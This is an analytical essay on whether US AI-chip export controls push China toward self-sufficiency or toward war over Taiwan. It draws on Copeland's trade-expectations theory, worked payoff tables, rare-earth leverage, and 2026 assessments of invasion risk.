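Spending is better evidence of China's expectations because it commits money. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan. It raised 204 billion yuan for a second fund in 2019, after Washington restricted sales to the Chinese telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei, and 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for a third in 2024. In its proposals for the 2026–30 five-year plan, the Communist Party calls for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other key technologies. The first fund predates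 the controls, so they did not create this policy, but the later sums are consistent with growing pessimism about foreign supply.

The most telling evidence is that Beijing withheld permission for large-scale imports of H200s after Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting to enter the mainland, according to AsiaOne. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. An H200 has roughly the processing power of an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong were equal to about 60% of the foreign computing power that China was forecast to rent that year.

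China gave up these chips during a shortage. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that in September Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand at home. A government confident of buying Nvidia's chips for the next ten years would have little reason to hold back its own companies in this way.

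But Beijing may have other reasons for refusing. It may be protecting Huawei from a better competitor, as many governments protect young industries, or holding out for Blackwell chips. Lutnick's remark about addiction gave it a further reason, since a buyer may turn down a sale whose stated purpose is to make it dependent, even if it doesn't expect an immediate cut-off. Chinese companies seem to weigh the risk differently from their government. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects that developers will keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable.

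American policy reversals make this harder to interpret. Within two years Washington banned the H20, allowed it, licensed the more powerful H200 and then closed off much of the rental market. A Chinese planner could reasonably conclude either that lobbying and summits can reopen sales or that no supply is safe because any president can end it. Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend towards tighter controls, "albeit in fits and starts". If Beijing sees the same trend, it probably expects to be offered chips at least a generation behind the best, on terms that Washington can withdraw.

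Frequent reversals may leave Beijing's estimate of future supply near the middle of Copeland's scale but make its leaders much less sure of that estimate. A cautious government will then prepare for the worse outcome.

### Self-sufficiency in the worked example

Copeland holds that states turn to self-sufficiency reluctantly, because they give up the gains from specialising. But suppose the dependent state in the earlier invented example builds enough industry at home to reduce its loss from a cut-off from 15 to 4. Even if a cut-off were certain, the state would then do better to accept it, at −4, than to go to war, at −5.

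But the new industry is expensive, and its products may be worse than imports. If this lowers the value of continued trade from 10 to 6, the value of peace becomes 6*p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 4.

| Chance that trade continues | Value of peace, dependent state | Value of peace, self-sufficient state |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +7.5 | +5 |
| 73% | +3.3 | +3.3 |
| 40% | −5 | 0 |
| 0% | −15 | −4 |

When the chance of continued trade is 90%, the state does better by staying dependent, which explains the reluctance. Below about 73% it does better by building its own industry, and war becomes attractive only below 40%. A government that grows steadily more pessimistic about trade should therefore start building factories long before it considers war, and China's behaviour fits that order.

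This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the state has time to get its new factories working. Until then, it would still lose close to 15 from a cut-off, and the American limits on memory and equipment prolong that period. Washington withholds both the best chips and the machines to make them, which lowers the chance of continued supply and keeps the loss from a cut-off high.

The second assumption is that war still costs 5. Some of that cost comes from losing trade, and a self-sufficient state has less trade to lose. If war cost it only 3, fighting would again look better than accepting a cut-off that was sure to come. Self-sufficiency reduces the fear that drives a preventive war, but it also reduces the opportunity cost that liberals say discourages one.

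### Rare earths and mutual dependence

The United States depends on China too. In his 2025 interview, Copeland treated rare earths, his example of a small but indispensable import, as China's counter-leverage. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. Xi had described this strategy in an April 2020 speech, which the party journal *Qiushi* published that autumn. He wanted to make international supply chains depend more on China so that China could deter foreigners from cutting off its supplies.

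China has since used this leverage several times. The day after the December 2024 chip rules, it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, minor metals used in electronics and weapons. In April 2025 it answered Trump's tariffs by requiring licenses to export seven rare earths, and some foreign carmakers soon had to stop production. Its October 2025 controls went further and applied to goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as the American chip rules apply abroad.

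The pressure won concessions from Washington. According to SemiAnalysis, Lutnick said Washington had to let Nvidia resume sales to China so that China would restart shipments of essential materials. The United States also suspended its rule on the affiliates of listed companies when China suspended its October controls. Both suspensions now run until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) and BIS, so each government can revive its measure if the other does.

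This balance has probably steadied expectations about trade in general. Each side has felt what the other can do, and both have chosen to keep talking. Ryan Hass, a former White House adviser on China, said in The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026) that Beijing wants to prolong the "fragile stability" for as long as it can. The spiral has also been milder than the one before 1941, because China has mostly responded with its own export controls rather than by seizing territory.

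The balance of leverage has done less to restrain chip controls. Washington issued its November rule days before a summit, despite the risk to its supply of rare earths, and the meeting brought no new agreement on technology or rare earths, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). Each side's leverage is also likely to shrink, because using it gives the other side a reason to find new suppliers. In July 2025, after China first required export licenses for rare earths, the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine. China is developing alternative chip suppliers on a far larger scale.

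Mutual dependence can therefore reduce tension over the next few months and still worsen the outlook for the next ten years, and leaders in Copeland's theory look years ahead. The 2025 truce lasted a year, and its latest extension lasts two months. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the extension would allow "more time to see what we can do".

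## Do chip controls make an attack on Taiwan more attractive?

Chip controls could make war over Taiwan more attractive to Beijing in three ways. China might invade to seize the island's chip factories. It might attack because it expects to fall further behind the United States in AI. Or it might attack for some other reason with less hesitation, because war can't cut off chips that Washington already withholds. Seizing the factories makes little economic sense. The other two possibilities are harder to dismiss, but the case for them rests on reasoning about incentives, not on evidence of what China's leaders think.

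### Seizing the factories

China might get no chips from captured factories, whereas Japan in 1941 could expect captured oil fields to produce oil. According to Pham and Scholten's *The Chain of Peace* (2026), TSMC's most advanced production lines need ASML's Dutch machines, which contain German light sources and optics. They also need Japanese speciality chemicals and design software that is mostly American. ASML and TSMC can reportedly also disable the machines remotely. Pham and Scholten accept that if TSMC could make its chips with Taiwanese inputs alone, China would have good reason to invade.

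*Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2023) also argues that China could not run seized plants without American and allied technology, which Washington would presumably withhold. Even a peaceful takeover might not secure the chips. Bloomberg Economics (2026) notes that Washington might respond by extending its export controls to Taiwan.

Pham and Scholten's academic study, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), tests the wider claim that production spread across many countries deters war better than ordinary trade does. They compared all international crises to see which ones escalated, using qualitative comparative analysis, a method that looks for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. They found that complex production chains have a pacifying effect on the whole, and then used the chip industry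 as a case study of how this works between Taipei, Beijing and Washington.

The comparison includes only states already in a crisis, so we can use it to study escalation but not whether trade prevents quarrels. There has also been no earlier crisis in which one great power threatened the main source of another's advanced chips. The case study makes the mechanism plausible, but China has had many other reasons not to invade.

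Pham and Scholten think Copeland's argument holds for simple trade but misses the differences between goods. In their view, a worried state's choice depends on its alternatives, and conquest is useful only when taking the territory also secures the goods. This corrects one of the theory's inputs but doesn't overturn the theory, because Copeland already compares peace with the expected value of war, and a factory that stops working lowers that value.

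In the invented example used throughout, a cut-off that is sure to happen is worth −15 to the dependent state and war is worth −5. Suppose now that war is worth −5 only if the state can run the factories. If it cannot, war is worth −20, which is worse than the cut-off. The state may not know in advance whether it could run them.

| Chance that trade continues | Value of peace | War looks better if the chance of running the factories is above |
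|---|---|---|
| 40% | −5 | No chance is high enough |
| 20% | −10 | 67% |
| 0% | −15 | 33% |

Even a state certain to lose its trade would therefore need a one-in-three chance of running the factories for fighting to be the better choice. Copeland's analogy with oil assumes that a state is almost certain to be able to run what it seizes.

China's own plans also count against the idea that it would attack Taiwan to seize its chip factories. In September 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* reported that Chinese regulators were considering whether to stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from having advanced chips made abroad, including at TSMC. China would have little reason to reduce its companies' reliance on Taiwan's factories if it wanted to take Taiwan for them.

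The export controls do not remove this obstacle to seizure, because it depends on what TSMC buys from its suppliers rather than what China buys from TSMC. The obstacle would weaken if China learned to make the most advanced lithography machines itself, but Pham and Scholten cite assessments that this will not happen before 2030.

### Striking before falling further behind

China could also attack to stop the United States from getting the chips, a goal that would not require the captured factories to work.

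*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) argues that Beijing might consider a strike on Taiwan if it believed it was falling irrevocably behind in AI. TSMC has begun making AI chips in Arizona, but the chips still have to go back to Taiwan for packaging, the step that connects and encloses the finished silicon. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think the United States is unlikely to gain much independence from Taiwan before 2030. A strike would therefore do the United States more damage now than in ten years, which gives China a reason to act sooner.

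The technology analyst Ben Thompson makes a similar argument in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*. He thinks China has held off attacking Taiwan partly because its military position improves every year. He argues that waiting would become the riskier choice if the United States were about to develop AI with decisive military uses while China remained cut off from advanced chips. He adds in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* that China could destroy TSMC's factories with missiles, without invading.

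This is preventive war in Copeland's sense, with AI making it worse to fall behind. Suppose the dependent state in the example faces a certain cut-off, at −15, and its rival's lead in AI would lower its payoff by another 10. Peace is then worth −25. War is worth −20 if it stops the rival from gaining that lead, and −30 if it doesn't, because the state then suffers the losses from both the war and the lead. Fighting is the better choice only if war has a more than even chance of preventing that lead.

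Destroying TSMC's factories might not help China catch up in AI. It would stop most of the supply of new AI chips, but American companies would keep their existing data centres, which far exceed China's. Thompson himself puts Intel only a few years behind TSMC. China would also be trying to catch up during a war that disrupted its own industry. Bloomberg Economics assumes Chinese manufacturers would face a 30% shortfall in chips.

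There is also little sign that Beijing sees AI in these terms. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick say that outsiders cannot easily tell whether China's leaders expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. They add that China appears to be focusing on practical uses such as robotics and may regard predictions of AGI as hype. The 2026 article from the Council on Foreign Relations also reports that Chinese models seemed to have narrowed the American lead since May. A government that is a few months behind has much less reason to risk war than one that thinks it can never catch up.

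These reassuring signs could change quickly if an AI breakthrough gave the United States a visible military advantage. China's leaders could act on a fear of AGI even if they were wrong about it.

### Having less to lose

The idea that chips protect Taiwan is called the "silicon shield". According to Asia Times, the writer Craig Addison argued that China would hesitate to attack a supplier it needed, and that other countries would be more likely to oppose an attack because they needed the chips too.

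Export controls weaken the Chinese half of that shield. This is the liberals' opportunity-cost argument in reverse, because stopping the trade in peacetime leaves less for a war to destroy. The effect matters even if China's leaders do not fear decline, provided they have some other reason to want Taiwan.

The earlier example of a partner that withholds one product shows how much might change. There is still a 90% chance that all other trade continues. War is worth −20 because it stops the factories.

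| Product that the partner withholds | Value of peace | How much better peace is than war |
|---|---|---|
| None | +7.5 | 27.5 |
| One that the economy can replace at modest cost | +5.7 | 25.7 |
| One that much of the economy cannot work without | −8.7 | 11.3 |

Peace remains the better choice in every row, but its advantage shrinks as the missing product becomes more important. A state with a strong political motive for war might then go to war when it previously would not have.

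China still buys many other chips from Taiwan. It took 53.8% of Taiwan's chip exports in 2023, down from 61.2% in 2020, according to ISDP's *The Silicon Shield Erosion*. The fall began before the October 2022 controls, and ISDP attributes part of it to China's own industrial policy. According to Asia Times, Taiwan supplies about a third of China's chips.

Chinese smartphone makers' dependence on TSMC still helps deter an attack on Taiwan, but export controls weaken that deterrent. In the industry section of the Bloomberg Economics report, Bloomberg Intelligence warns that losing TSMC could hurt Xiaomi, Vivo, Oppo and Honor, because it makes most of the chips they buy from Qualcomm and MediaTek. Huawei would suffer less because it has its own supply chain, which it built up after Washington barred it from using TSMC in 2020. If other Chinese companies did the same, a war would do less damage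 to China's economy.

Thompson would therefore let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips and have their own designs made at TSMC, while tightening the ban on chip-making equipment. This goes further than Copeland's advice in 2022 but follows the same logic of keeping China supplied and dependent. Thompson admits that this policy would "unleash China in terms of AI", which the controls are meant to prevent.

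Pham and Scholten prefer narrower controls that cover only technology with direct military uses and have expiry dates and clear conditions for removal. They argue that broad restrictions force China to replace foreign suppliers in peacetime, so war would no longer cut it off from suppliers it needs. But they acknowledge that their advice depends on when war is most likely. If that is in the next few years, slowing China down now may be worth some loss of deterrence later.

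They give a similar warning about reshoring, or moving production back home. If the United States could make all the chips it needs, it would have less reason to defend Taiwan. They worry about attempts to reproduce the whole supply chain inside the United States, but they don't object to a TSMC plant in Arizona, which provides a reserve while the wider network stays spread across allied countries.

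This conflicts with the argument about a strike on American supply. New factories in Arizona make Taiwan a less valuable target but may also make Washington less willing to defend it. While the factories are being built, China could expect both changes and would have to decide which mattered more. If it waited, it would lose the chance to cripple American AI but might face a weaker American commitment to defend Taiwan.

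Belief in the shield may carry a cost of its own. Defense Priorities thinks that it has probably contributed to Taiwan's low defence spending.

### The expected cost of a war

Advanced AI chips are only a small part of what China would put at risk by attacking Taiwan. In January 2024, Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of annual world output, as reported in The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*. Bloomberg's February 2026 update put the cost of a US–China war at $10.6 trillion, or 9.6%, in the first year.

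| First-year change in GDP | War | Blockade of Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | −40% | −12.5% |
| China | −11% | −8.9% |
| United States | −6.6% | −3.2% |
| World | −9.6% | −5.3% |

The estimates combine lost chips, lost trade and falling financial markets. The 40% for Taiwan is an assumption based on other modern wars. In its war scenario, Bloomberg Economics assumes that all trade between the United States and China stops and that American allies put 50% tariffs on Chinese goods. It leaves out any American shortage of rare earths and other critical minerals, so the US loss could be larger. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) predicts that such a crisis would be much more damaging than the closure of the Strait of Hormuz during that year's Iran war.

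China's estimated loss from a war, 11%, is smaller than the 17% that Copeland quoted from Bloomberg in 2025. The two estimates may rest on different assumptions, so the difference between them does not show how far the shield has weakened. Even an 11% loss would be far larger than any plausible loss from the chip controls alone.

The assumption that trade would stop may be wrong. Grinberg's 2026 article *The Paradox of Wartime Commerce* shows that states often trade with their enemies during war. In most great-power wars since 1854, the two sides continued some trade. Russian gas kept flowing through Ukraine for nearly three years after the 2022 invasion. Britain licensed imports of German hosiery needles during the First World War because its textile industry could not do without them.

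Grinberg argues that governments at war consider how quickly the enemy could turn a product into military strength. They may keep selling it if that would take longer than they expect the war to last, or if stopping would permanently damage an important industry at home. They cut off more goods as a war grows longer, and nearly everything when they believe their survival is at stake.

If Chinese leaders expected a short war and continued trade, the threat of sanctions would deter them less than Copeland supposes. But Grinberg's argument gives them little reason to expect the chip trade to continue. Fighting around Taiwan could stop the factories and close the shipping lanes whatever the two governments decided about trade. AI chips would also be among the first goods Washington withheld if it expected them to help Chinese forces during the war.

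Supporters of "de-risking" worry about the opposite problem, that China could do too much damage to the United States. As Grinberg summarises their case, Beijing could withhold metals, components and medicines in a crisis. On this view, reducing this dependence should strengthen deterrence, because Beijing would find threats from Washington and its allies more credible. American concessions over rare earths in 2025 support this concern. Grinberg thinks policymakers exaggerate China's leverage because they assume that war ends trade.

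De-risking of this kind need not weaken the silicon shield. New sources of rare earths would make it easier for the United States to withstand Chinese pressure without reducing the American stake in Taiwan. Making all of America's advanced chips at home would reduce that stake, and this is the part of the programme that Pham and Scholten oppose.

### Political motives and the current risk

China claimed Taiwan long before the island made advanced chips. According to the 2026 Council on Foreign Relations article, Beijing wants unification regardless of any economic benefit, and competition over AI has changed Taiwan's importance to Washington more than its importance to Beijing. The US company Nvidia relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan for its newest AI system alone.

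Politics could also outweigh the economic cost. The Council on Foreign Relations concluded in 2023 that China would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence, regardless of the damage to its own economy. It accepted that chips make war more damaging but doubted that they protect Taiwan from attack. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, who take the danger of a strike over AI seriously, still expect political considerations to take priority.

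If that is right, chip controls are unlikely to cause a war by themselves. They could affect its timing, or tip a close decision toward attack, by convincing China's leaders that waiting is more dangerous or that they have less to lose by attacking.

Recent assessments of the invasion risk mostly concern politics and military readiness. *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that US officials think an invasion before 2028 is increasingly unlikely, and none of the reasons they gave involved chips. They believe that Xi told his forces to be ready by 2027, but that his anti-corruption purges have delayed them. They also think Beijing wants to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election brings in a friendlier government. One official said "2028 becomes pretty sporty" if the ruling Democratic Progressive Party wins again.

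Liu (2026), in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, points to heavy investment in Fujian, the Chinese province opposite Taiwan, as a sign that Beijing is patient. China is expanding an airport three kilometres from Taiwanese-held Kinmen and building railways and industrial parks along the coast. A government that expected war soon would probably build elsewhere, though Beijing could change its mind after spending the money.

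Admiral Sam Paparo, who leads US forces in the Pacific, sounded more worried in December 2026, when he said that China was growing more confident it could take Taiwan. By his count, China had added more than 30 warships, 200 fighter aircraft and 800 ballistic missiles in 18 months (Altman, 2026, *China's Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing*). He also warned against treating 2027 as a fixed date. His view is compatible with the US officials' view, since China can become more capable without deciding to attack.

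Bloomberg Economics likewise thinks that war is probably not imminent but that the risk is rising. It considers increased tension short of a major crisis the most likely of its five scenarios for the next five years. It considers a full blockade unlikely because one could lead to war without securing control of Taiwan.

Taiwan's local elections in November 2026 did not make clear who would win the 2028 presidential election. *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026* (Ha, 2026) reports that the Democratic Progressive Party made large gains but failed to unseat Kuomintang mayors in key cities. The Kuomintang favours closer ties with China, so Chinese officials who hope for a friendlier government in Taipei still have a reason to wait.
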